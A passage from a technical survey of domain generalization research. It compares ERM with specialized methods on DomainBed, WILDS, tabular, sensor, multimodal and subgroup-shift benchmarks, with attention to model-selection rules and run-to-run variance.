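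On PACS, the gap between oracle selection and training-domain validation widened with a larger hyperparameter search. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 hyperparameter combinations for ERM instead of 20, the oracle score rose from 86.7 to 88.0, while the score under training-domain validation went from 85.5 to 85.2. The larger search apparently produced better networks, but validation on the source domains did not select them.

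Outside Colored MNIST, the oracle results give little support to the idea that specialized methods tie with ERM because poor selection hides their best networks. With oracle selection for every method, CORAL averages 69.2, Mixup 69.0 and ERM 68.7. Two other methods tie with ERM and nine score lower, including IRM at 66.9 despite its large win on Colored MNIST. There are exceptions on individual datasets, such as VLCS, where domain-adversarial training leads ERM by 2.1 points under the oracle and by 1.1 under training-domain validation. The oracle chooses from only 20 combinations, so these results don't show how a method would perform with settings outside the search.

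The paper's claim that no method beats ERM by more than one point fails only under leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL leads by 1.8 points. Nearly two thirds of this lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where results varied widely between repetitions. CORAL's 2.8-point lead on OfficeHome is more reliable and is similar to its 2.2-point lead there under training-domain validation.

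The exception matters less in practice because leave-one-domain-out validation was the worst of the three rules. All fourteen methods had a lower average with it than with training-domain validation, and CORAL's 65.0 is below the 66.6 that ERM reached with training-domain validation. ERM's unusual failure on Colored MNIST accounts for well over half of its drop, but ERM also lost an average of 1.7 points on the five datasets not based on MNIST.

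### Validation on other unseen domains

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) took a different view of validation data in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Most of its tests of generalization to new domains include a validation set from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. For example, iWildCam has photographs from 243 wildlife cameras for training, 32 others for validation and 48 others for testing. In Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumors in images of tissue, three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data.

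Koh and colleagues tuned ERM once on this OOD validation set and once on an ID validation set, for the six datasets that allowed the comparison. OOD validation gave better test results on three datasets. The iWildCam score, which weights rare and common species equally, rose from 29.8 to 31.0. Accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.3% on Camelyon17, and from 31.9% to 32.8% in the worst region of a satellite-image dataset. Results on the other three datasets were the same.

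The evidence that OOD validation helps is modest. Accuracy on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 points across ten training runs, so even the 4.5-point gain could be partly luck. OOD validation also did not reliably rank different methods on Camelyon17. CORAL and IRM each scored 86.2% at the validation hospital and ERM scored 84.9%, but at the test hospital ERM scored 70.3%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%.

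Koh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement with DomainBed may come from the number and similarity of the domains. When 243 cameras supply the training data, accuracy on 32 new cameras is probably a good predictor of accuracy on the next 48. PACS has only three source domains, and how well a model handles cartoons may be a poor predictor of how well it handles sketches. The number of domains cannot explain the result on Camelyon17, which has only three training hospitals, but similarity might, because its hospitals are more alike than photographs and drawings are.

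One difference in procedure favors WILDS. Leave-one-domain-out validation must remove its validation domain from the training data, so it evaluates hyperparameters using networks trained on less data. WILDS trains every candidate on the full training set and chooses between them using labeled data from an extra domain. In Camelyon17, this extra data is about 35,000 labeled images from a fourth hospital. Someone with such data could also add it to the training set, and the comparison does not test which use would help more.

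Later experiments do not generally support choosing a model by its performance on unfamiliar domains. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested networks on new combinations of familiar attributes. In-distribution validation usually led to better choices than validation on a held-out combination, though it still fell 9.26% short of the oracle on average. The held-out set contained only one combination, so it may have been too narrow to guide selection well.

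Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that combines the two kinds of validation. For each target domain, every rule chose from the same 64 combinations of hyperparameters. The new rule first keeps the 16 with the highest accuracy on set-aside source data. It then trains networks with each source domain $e$ left out and measures their accuracy $A_e$ on that domain. From the 16 combinations it picks the one with the largest value of

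$$\operatorname{mean}_e(A_e)-\operatorname{SD}_e(A_e),$$

averaged over three training runs. This rewards settings that do well on every left-out domain and penalizes those that do well on some and badly on others.

Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and OfficeHome using the target results, then finalized it before testing it on Terra Incognita and SVIRO, a dataset whose ten domains are the interiors of different cars. This guards against a subtle kind of leakage, in which a rule uses no target data when it runs but was designed using target results from the same benchmark used to evaluate it.

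The rule beat training-domain validation on five of the 14 new target domains and lost on the other nine. The average gain, weighting the two datasets equally, was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. The rule lost slightly on SVIRO, so having nine fairly similar source domains for every target was not enough to make this kind of validation help, at least for networks that Zaveri trained for only 200 steps.

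A simpler criterion did no better in Zaveri's earlier experiments. It scored each setting by the mean of the average and the lowest accuracy on left-out domains, which required three times as much training per setting. Its effect on PACS was −0.12 points, with an interval that included zero, while on a collection of product reviews it did slight but measurable harm (−0.34 points).

Liu and colleagues chose between checkpoints using the probabilities that a network assigns to its answers. They kept only the checkpoints whose source accuracy was within half a point of the best, then picked the one with the most reliable probabilities on source data. In 360 training runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, this rule improved the probabilities on the target domain. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.50, so it may not have improved at all.

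The restriction to nearly optimal checkpoints was essential. When Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by calibration alone, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy, they selected the untrained network at step 0 in about 95% of the OfficeHome runs. Its accuracy on the target was around 2%. An untrained network gives each of the 65 classes low confidence and is rarely right, so its confidence matches its accuracy well. Leave-one-domain-out validation on Colored MNIST also favored a network that had learned nothing.

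### Selection when some groups are rare

Under subpopulation shift, the validation data contain every group in the test data, but the rare groups hardly affect average accuracy. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters using SubpopBench, a benchmark on which they also compared 20 algorithms. They trained many different methods on six datasets and compared criteria for when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points lower worst-group accuracy was, on average, under each criterion than with an oracle that picks the best stopping point for the worst group.

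| Criterion on the validation set | Loss against the oracle |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 |
| Smallest difference in accuracy between classes | 2.7 |
| F1 score on the worst class | 5.1 |
| Overall area under the ROC curve | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

None of these criteria requires group labels. On CelebA, for example, computing worst-class accuracy requires knowing only which people are blond, not which of them are men. Selecting from the same networks with a different criterion can change the reported worst-group accuracy by about 13 points, even though the training method is unchanged.

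Selecting by overall accuracy loses 14 to 31 points on the four datasets that Yang and colleagues classify as having imbalanced classes, but only 2 and 5 points on the other two. Worst-class accuracy probably works so well because the rare groups in the four imbalanced datasets tend to belong to rare classes. It may help less when a rare group is part of a common class, since the rest of the class can hide the group's errors.

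Choosing a model directly by worst-group accuracy avoids this problem but requires group labels for the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* argues that this should count as oracle selection for any method that claims not to need group labels. Otherwise, a gain that comes from tuning with those labels can be mistaken for an effect of the method.

Even with group labels, the validation set may contain too few examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied this situation on synthetic and real images, using scarce training data and the same very strong spurious correlation in the training and validation sets. Earlier papers, including the one that introduced Group DRO for neural networks, often had validation sets with plenty of minority examples,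 which made tuning easier than it would be in many medical applications.

Delzer and Bender started with networks that had already learned the spurious correlation and compared five ways to correct them. One was Group DRO. Another was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable. Simple arithmetic shows why. If a network is right on 80% of a group and the validation set has only ten images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

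$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{10}}\approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percentage points. Two settings would have to differ enormously before such a test could separate them, and the best of many settings will often be one that was merely lucky on those ten images.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistently effective method in the study, alters each image just enough to change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If the network changed its answer because of a watermark, the teacher says no, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The share of alterations on which the teacher and network agree can also be used to select a model, and this requires no group labels. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, although experiments can use an unbiased model instead. The method has an advantage over the other four because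 the teacher already knows which features matter. Bender helped develop it, so its first place needs confirmation from others.

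## Comparisons on real-world shifts and other kinds of data

DomainBed tests whether a network trained on photographs and cartoons also works on sketches, which few people need. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose more realistic shifts for WILDS. Later benchmarks also compared domain generalization methods with standard training, using tables of numbers, phone sensor data, and video with sound.

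### The ten WILDS datasets

Each dataset had to meet three conditions. The shift had to occur in practice, and it had to substantially lower an ordinary model's performance. The training data also had to come from several labeled domains, so that a method could learn from the differences between them. The table gives ERM's results, and higher is better in every row.

| Dataset and task | What changes | Measure | ID | OOD |
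|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumors in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: lab results for molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads in field images | Country and session | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
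| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Lower of two correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
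| Py150: code completion | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The simplest way to measure a drop in performance is to compare results on new data from the training domains with results on the test domains, but this can overstate the effect of the shift if the test domains are harder in themselves. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to pick out where they grow densely, even for a model trained on those fields. To account for this in RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues trained a comparison model with some test-domain data mixed into its training set, then evaluated it on the test domains. On FMoW, this model reached 48.6% in the worst region, 16 points more than the ordinary model. The same type of network can therefore do much better on these images, so a specialized method had room to improve on ERM, though nobody knew whether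 this was also true of the cartoons and sketches in DomainBed.

Other rows are harder to interpret. The 93.2% on Camelyon17 is for new images from the three training hospitals, so the 22.9-point drop includes any extra difficulty of the test hospital's images. Koh and colleagues measured iWildCam and Py150 the same way, but there the test data is less likely to be harder in itself, because they divided hundreds of cameras and thousands of repositories at random.

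Most of the 18-point drop in the Amazon row comes from differences between individual reviewers, not from the shift to new ones. The ID figure is average accuracy, while the OOD figure is accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Koh and colleagues found that tenth-percentile accuracy was about equally low for new reviewers and those seen in training. A method that helped only with new reviewers would therefore gain little.

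### ERM against CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

Koh and colleagues trained each method with the same default network and chose its settings on validation data from further domains. CORAL and IRM do not carry over easily to object detection, so the GlobalWheat row has gaps. (ERM's score there differs from the one above because the two comparisons used slightly different test sets.)

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
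|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

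Outside CivilComments, ERM scores higher than the method it is compared with in 24 of 25 comparisons. In the other, CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points on iWildCam.

This is a worse result for the specialized methods than DomainBed's, where they nearly tied with ERM. IRM scored almost 22 points below ERM on RxRx1 and 16 below it on iWildCam. Since IRM with a light penalty behaves much like ERM, gaps this large suggest that the search left out light penalties or that some other part of IRM's training lowered its scores. The results are therefore better evidence about strong penalties than about the best these methods can do.

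Group DRO was designed for subpopulation shifts like the one in CivilComments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to the implementation, which showed the network more examples from the minority groups. Even Group DRO's 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%.

The ERM scores could also have been higher. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) raised them by evaluating more often during training, selecting a separate checkpoint for each performance measure, and changing the batch size on FMoW. According to the paper, these minor changes made a relatively large difference, mainly on FMoW.

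### Variation between runs on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is the medical test that people cite most readily, but its results vary greatly from one training run to the next. The standard deviations for the four methods range from 6.4 to 8.1 points. If each method has a standard deviation of 7 points and a researcher trains it three times, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

$$7\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx 5.7$$

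points. A true advantage of 5 points would usually go undetected. Ten runs per method bring the standard error down to about 3 points. By that standard CORAL's 10.8-point deficit is probably real, while Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points could easily be chance.

Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, found even more variation. Over five runs, ERM averaged 63.9% with a spread of 11.3 points, and domain-adversarial training averaged 69.8% with a spread of 4.1 points. The six-point difference between the averages is about as large as its standard error.

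Hong's own method reached 93.9%, with a spread of only 1.6 points. Hospitals stain tissue with the same two dyes but in different shades and strengths, so the method separates each image into dye colors and concentrations, then changes them in whatever way makes the network's error largest. It limits the changes to the range found in 1,000 training images and trains the network on the altered images. Simple random changes to the staining reached 88.4%. A competing method that varied general properties such as contrast and sharpness scored 56.4%, below ERM.

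Both stain-based methods depend on knowing in advance what differs between hospitals. Hong also offers a statistical guarantee that a new hospital's staining will fall within the chosen range. That guarantee assumes that new images resemble a random draw from the training images, but images from a new hospital may not.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) had already obtained a similar gain by varying features that differ between domains and preserving those that matter for the label. This raised accuracy on Camelyon17 to 90.5%, from 75.3% for the best competing method, and the iWildCam score from 33.3 to 36.5. Methods that penalize differences between domains mostly scored below a model with no such augmentation, although they did better out of domain than expected from their in-domain scores. The advantage of targeted augmentation shrank to 2 points on Camelyon17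 and 1.1 on iWildCam when training started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions.

### The WILDS leaderboard

The public WILDS leaderboard's guidelines for comparing training algorithms call for the default network and no outside data, but many high scores on iWildCam and FMoW come from larger networks with extensive pretraining. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) listed the top four iWildCam entries at the time, two of which were plain ERM with a larger network.

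In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported scores above every earlier leaderboard entry on both datasets. The table shows AutoFT alongside some of the entries they listed. ViT-L is a large vision transformer.

| Dataset | Method | Network | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Group DRO | ResNet-50 | 23.8 |
| iWildCam | Copy-Paste | ResNet-50 | 36.5 |
| iWildCam | ERM | ViT-L | 41.4 |
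| iWildCam | Model Soups | ViT-L | 43.3 |
| iWildCam | FLYP | ViT-L, larger images | 46.0 |
| iWildCam | AutoFT | ViT-L, larger images | 52.0 |
| FMoW | Group DRO | DenseNet-121 | 31.1 |
| FMoW | LISA | DenseNet-121 | 35.5 |
| FMoW | ERM with augmentation | DenseNet-121 | 35.7 |
| FMoW | Deep feature reweighting | DenseNet-121 | 42.8 |
| FMoW | ERM | ViT-L | 46.1 |
| FMoW | Model Soups | ViT-L | 47.6 |
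| FMoW | Freeze-Embed | ViT-L, larger images | 50.3 |
| FMoW | AutoFT | ViT-L, larger images | 51.8 |

Copy-Paste is an augmentation designed for wildlife photographs. Model Soups averages the weights of more than 70 networks trained with different settings. FLYP continues to train CLIP with its original image-and-caption objective, and Freeze-Embed leaves CLIP's first layer unchanged. The top three methods on each dataset depend on pretraining, careful fine-tuning and, in several cases, weight averaging. None of them penalizes differences between source domains.

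Group DRO's scores come from much smaller networks, so this comparison does not show that domain labels are useless. With the same DenseNet-121, deep feature reweighting scored 7 points higher than ERM on FMoW. FMoW is scored on the worst region, and every region appears in training, so retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions could plausibly help.

AutoFT also benefits from data from unfamiliar domains, although it uses that data only to choose a training objective. It searches over the weights of nine loss terms, none of which compares source domains, and keeps the combination that does best on up to 1,000 labeled images from a different distribution. With a smaller CLIP network, ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.0 on iWildCam. AutoFT scored 35.8 when it chose the weights using photographs from the training cameras and 38.3 when it used photographs from other cameras. Most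 of its gain therefore came from having labeled photographs from new cameras. An objective learned on FMoW scored only 35.5 on iWildCam, so the search had not found an objective that works well on every dataset.

Pretraining does not remove the need for labeled examples. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 11.0 on iWildCam and 18.7 on FMoW. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found the same weakness in newer models that combine images and text. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 classified only 51% of Camelyon17 images correctly, which is close to guessing. Even after fine-tuning, a large gap remains between familiar and new conditions. On iWildCam, AutoFT's best network scored 63.5 on photographs from the training cameras and 52.0 on photographs from new ones.

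Recent work still focuses on adapting pretrained networks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reported the best OOD score on iWildCam among the CLIP fine-tuning methods it compared, but on FMoW it only matched a simple penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) adapts CLIP with a few unlabeled images from each new domain. It scored 46.5% in the worst region of FMoW, below AutoFT's result from 2024. The paper's ERM baseline scored 35.2 on iWildCam, almost the same as the 35.0 for ordinary fine-tuning in earlier work.

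The WILDS benchmark has changed little. In July 2026 its home page still announced version 2.0, which added unlabeled data to eight datasets. The code had last changed in January 2024, according to an April 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used a copy of Camelyon17 from another site because the official download server was unreachable.

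### Tables of numbers

Pretraining and image augmentation have no obvious equivalent for the tables of measurements that many industries use. Gardner and colleagues noted in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) that several standard domain generalization methods had apparently never been applied to such data.

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ERM with nine specialized methods on three tabular datasets. Two are for predicting the power that cargo ships use, one with simulated and one with real measurements, and their test data differ from the training data in wind speed and time period. The third is for predicting air temperature, and its test data come from later dates and from climates absent from the training data. Kolesnikov followed DomainBed's search procedure but chose models using shifted validation data. The table gives the average error for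 ERM and six of the nine methods, so lower is better.

| Method | Simulated ships (kW) | Real ships (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, familiar conditions | 875 | 996 | 1.353 |
| **ERM, shifted conditions** | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| MMD | 917 | 1,579 | 1.737 |
| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| Domain-adversarial | 1,029 | 1,714 | 1.770 |
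| IB-IRM | 1,136 | 1,531 | 1.759 |

IB-IRM, which combines IRM with IB-ERM's penalty, had the lowest error on real ships. Its error was 45 kW below ERM's, but ERM's result has an uncertainty of 133 kW. On simulated ships, IB-IRM had the highest error of all ten methods. The best improvement over ERM was under 3% on every dataset, while the shift raised ERM's error by 7%, 58% and 29%.

The validation data may have made it hard for any method to beat ERM. On real ships, ERM's validation error was 628 kW in shifted conditions and 1,002 kW in familiar ones, so the shift appeared to make the task easier. In the test period the order reversed, with errors of 1,576 kW in shifted conditions and 996 kW in familiar ones. Good performance on the validation shift was therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform on the test shift.

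More advanced networks did not help either. Two that represent each numerical input with a list of learned features reduced the validation error on data from real ships but tended to increase the test error. On the WILDS leaderboard, by contrast, larger pretrained networks brought most of the progress. Three datasets, two of them versions of the same problem, are too few to tell whether this difference holds for tabular data in general.

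### Smartphone sensors

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In one test they held out each of six datasets in turn, so the people, phones and recording procedures could all differ between training and testing. In the other they kept these the same and held out one of four positions on the body (thigh, shin, upper arm or waist).

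Changing only the body position produced a large shift. Napoli and Borin trained a simple classifier to tell two domains apart and converted its accuracy to a score from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. Pairs that differed only in body position averaged 0.91, compared with 0.78 for pairs from different datasets with roughly the same position. The score measures how easily a classifier can tell the sensor signals apart, so it does not directly show how much the change hurts activity recognition.

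The study compared 13 training objectives, including ERM, on four types of network. The alternatives rarely improved on ERM consistently. Pretraining on unlabeled sensor data helped in some settings. Dynamic Domain Generalization, which adds a module inside the network, gave the clearest improvement of any single change. The activities with the largest gains were a few that are easily confused, especially walking, running and using stairs.

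Earlier benchmarks usually changed only the objective, but Napoli and Borin also tested combinations of objective, pretraining and network modules. Some combinations gained more than the sum of their components' separate effects, so a method that seems useless compared with ERM could still help as part of a larger system. But with 260 combinations for each type of network, some would look good by chance, and the best ones changed with the network and the shift. An independent test of a combination chosen in advance would be stronger evidence.

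Model selection also limited the results. For these combined systems, choosing checkpoints on source data achieved only 53% of the gain available from oracle selection when the dataset changed, and 26% when the body position changed. On PACS, too, better networks were available than the ones chosen by source validation.

### Video, sound and other signals

Dong and colleagues compared ERM with eight methods for networks that combine several kinds of signal. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers 95 transfer tasks and involved training 7,402 networks. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, picked the best using source-domain validation data, and repeated it with two more random seeds.

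They concluded that specialized methods improve results only marginally and that ERM often matches or beats them. Their tables are more favorable to the specialized methods. The table below gives average accuracy in percent after training on several source domains. EPIC-Kitchens contains cooking actions filmed in three kitchens, and HAC contains actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The motor data combine vibration and sound under four operating conditions, and the sentiment data combine video, sound and text.

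| Method | EPIC, video and sound | EPIC, three signals | HAC, video and sound | HAC, three signals | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 59.78 | 63.02 | 68.93 | 67.89 | 69.90 | 65.63 |
| MOOSA | 63.76 | 67.51 | 70.95 | 70.17 | 78.23 | 66.60 |
| CMRF | 63.62 | 67.11 | 69.35 | 71.41 | 74.94 | 66.48 |
| JAT | 62.98 | 65.90 | 69.75 | 69.93 | 70.88 | 66.14 |
| SimMMDG | 63.44 | 68.09 | 70.81 | 69.38 | 73.83 | 64.68 |
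| MBCD | 64.87 | 67.34 | 70.17 | 71.30 | 69.14 | 62.34 |
| GMP | 62.63 | 64.83 | 68.72 | 69.86 | 77.47 | 62.35 |
| Trained on the target domain | 71.05 | 74.54 | 92.81 | 91.67 | 99.87 | 75.22 |

The best method gains about five points on both EPIC-Kitchens tests and more than eight on motor faults. On motor faults, MOOSA beats ERM under all four operating conditions, by between 6.8 and 9.1 points, so its gain does not come from one unusual target. "Marginal" is accurate for the sentiment results, where the largest gain is one point.

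There are ten such averages, counting two further pairs of signals on each of the video datasets. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT beat ERM on all ten, by an average of 3.5, 2.8 and 1.9 points respectively. Together, the eight specialized methods beat ERM in 71 of 80 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because many use the same videos, and the tables give no standard errors. Still, such a one-sided result would be surprising if ERM and the specialized methods were equally good.

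The rankings change considerably between tasks, as Dong and colleagues emphasize. MBCD has the highest average on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound but the lowest on motor faults. GMP comes second on motor faults but falls more than three points below ERM on sentiment. Anyone who chose MBCD for its EPIC-Kitchens results would have done slightly worse than ERM on motor faults. MOOSA would have been a safe choice on all of these tasks, but that is clear only from the test results.

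Some of the gains may come from combining signals better rather than from handling new domains. MOOSA trains the network to predict one signal from another and balances their influence, while CMRF tries to stop one signal from dominating training. ERM appears to have trouble combining signals regardless of the shift. Its accuracy on HAC fell by about one point when motion information was added to video and sound, while CMRF's rose by two. A method that combines signals better could also improve accuracy on familiar domains, so comparing ID accuracy would help separate the two explanations. JAT is closer to the methods in DomainBed because it applies domain-adversarial training to each signal and to their combination. It has the smallest average gain of the three methods that always beat ERM.

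On some tasks, even the larger gains leave most of the problem unsolved. A network trained on the target domain's own data reached almost 100% on motor faults, 30 points above ERM. MOOSA closed just over a quarter of that gap. All the methods also lost considerable accuracy when a signal was corrupted or missing.

### Shifts outside the benchmarks

WILDS consists of shifts that lower performance, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a change of domain does so in practice. Koh and colleagues left out several shifts in product category, reviewer and date in Amazon and Yelp reviews because most of them lowered accuracy only modestly. They also rejected a dataset of police stops in New York, where a model had to predict whether a pedestrian carried a weapon. The model's performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training on the groups with the worst performance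 did not reduce the differences. The cause was probably noisier data for those groups, which no domain generalization method could correct.

The selection also removed some problems that were too hard. In one genomics task, the model could not perform well across all cell types even when every type appeared in training, so a failure to generalize might have been due more to the model's limits than to the shift.

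Medicine has many cases of posterior drift, in which the right label for the same input changes, for example when doctors redefine a diagnosis or change a procedure. Koh and colleagues point out that the training data may not contain enough information to make a model robust to such an abrupt change. Privacy laws also keep many hospital records out of public benchmarks. Camelyon17 therefore covers a fairly favorable medical case, in which the definition of a tumor stays the same and the main difference between hospitals is probably stain color.

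## Comparisons on shifts in the mix of subgroups

CivilComments was the only WILDS dataset on which CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all beat ERM. It tests subpopulation shift, where every test group appears in training but some groups are rare. On benchmarks devoted to this kind of shift, ERM is also easier to beat, though simply rebalancing the data often works about as well as a more elaborate method. The gains mostly do not extend to groups that never appear in training, which domain generalization has to handle.

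### Why rebalancing can work

Suppose the training data mix several groups $g$ in proportions $\alpha_g$, and the test data mix the same groups in proportions $\beta_g$. If $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of a model $f$ on group $g$, then

$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\sum_g\alpha_g R_g(f),\qquad R_{\text{test}}(f)=\sum_g\beta_g R_g(f).$$

Weighting each example from group $g$ by $\beta_g/\alpha_g$ turns the training loss into an estimate of the test loss. Someone who does not know the test proportions $\beta_g$ can weight all groups equally or concentrate on the group with the highest loss. No weight helps if $\alpha_g=0$, because the training data then contain no examples from group $g$.

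Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) use a synthetic example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* to show how ERM fails when the groups are unequal in size. One feature identifies the class almost perfectly. A spurious feature agrees with the class in most examples and has a larger scale, so a model learns it faster. Another 1,200 features are noise. ERM uses the spurious feature to classify the majority of examples and memorizes the rest from their noise, so it can fit the training data with little use of the reliable feature. When Idrissi and colleagues discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, the spurious feature no longer predicts the class, and the model learns the reliable one.

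### Simple balancing against elaborate methods

Idrissi and colleagues then compared ERM, four ways of balancing data and two specialized methods on real datasets. Subsampling discards examples until all classes or groups are the same size, while reweighting draws examples from small classes or groups more often. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first one misclassified. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

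| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
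| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling beats ERM by 5.3 points on average and comes within 1.7 points of Group DRO. On Waterbirds, it uses only 224 of the original 4,795 images, because the smallest of the four groups has 56 images and the others are cut to the same size.

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2 and Group DRO 81.3. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", but these words appear in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so subsampling leaves about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs. The network must learn the whole task from those pairs, whereas Group DRO can correct for the negation words and still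 use all the data.

All seven methods used group labels for model selection. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, each method's average worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. The smallest drop, 10.4 points for group subsampling, is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst averages in the table.

Like Group DRO, reweighting loses its effect once a network fits every training example, so it depends more than subsampling does on early stopping or strong regularization. Without either, group reweighting lost 12 points, Group DRO lost 10.3, and group subsampling lost 1.5. The best reweighted network on CelebA stopped training after about three passes and had seen only 44% of the majority examples, so reweighting acted as a kind of subsampling. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin linear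 classifier, discarding data to balance the groups can reduce worst-group error when extreme values are common.

### Four kinds of shift in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. They describe each input $x$ by core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label $y$, and attributes $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives

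$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the relation between core features and label stays fixed. A shift can therefore come from the attributes, through the middle factor, or from the class frequencies $P(y)$. This leads to four basic types:

| Shift | What is unusual about the training data | Example |
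|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute tends to accompany one class | Cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors (MetaShift) |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | Chest X-rays include few patients of some races and sexes (MIMIC-CXR) |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer than others | Hospital notes for predicting death come mostly from patients who survived (MIMICNotes) |
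| Unseen attributes | Some attribute values are missing | Certain objects never appear in certain settings, such as on grass (NICO++) |

Many datasets combine several types of shift, so Yang and colleagues classified each dataset by its strongest type. Their main test used no group labels for training or validation. Without those labels, methods that normally work on groups work on classes instead, so Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst class. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and nine of the alternatives, and shows CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, separately.

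| Method | All 12 datasets | CheXpert | Other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 66.2 | 75.8 | 65.4 |
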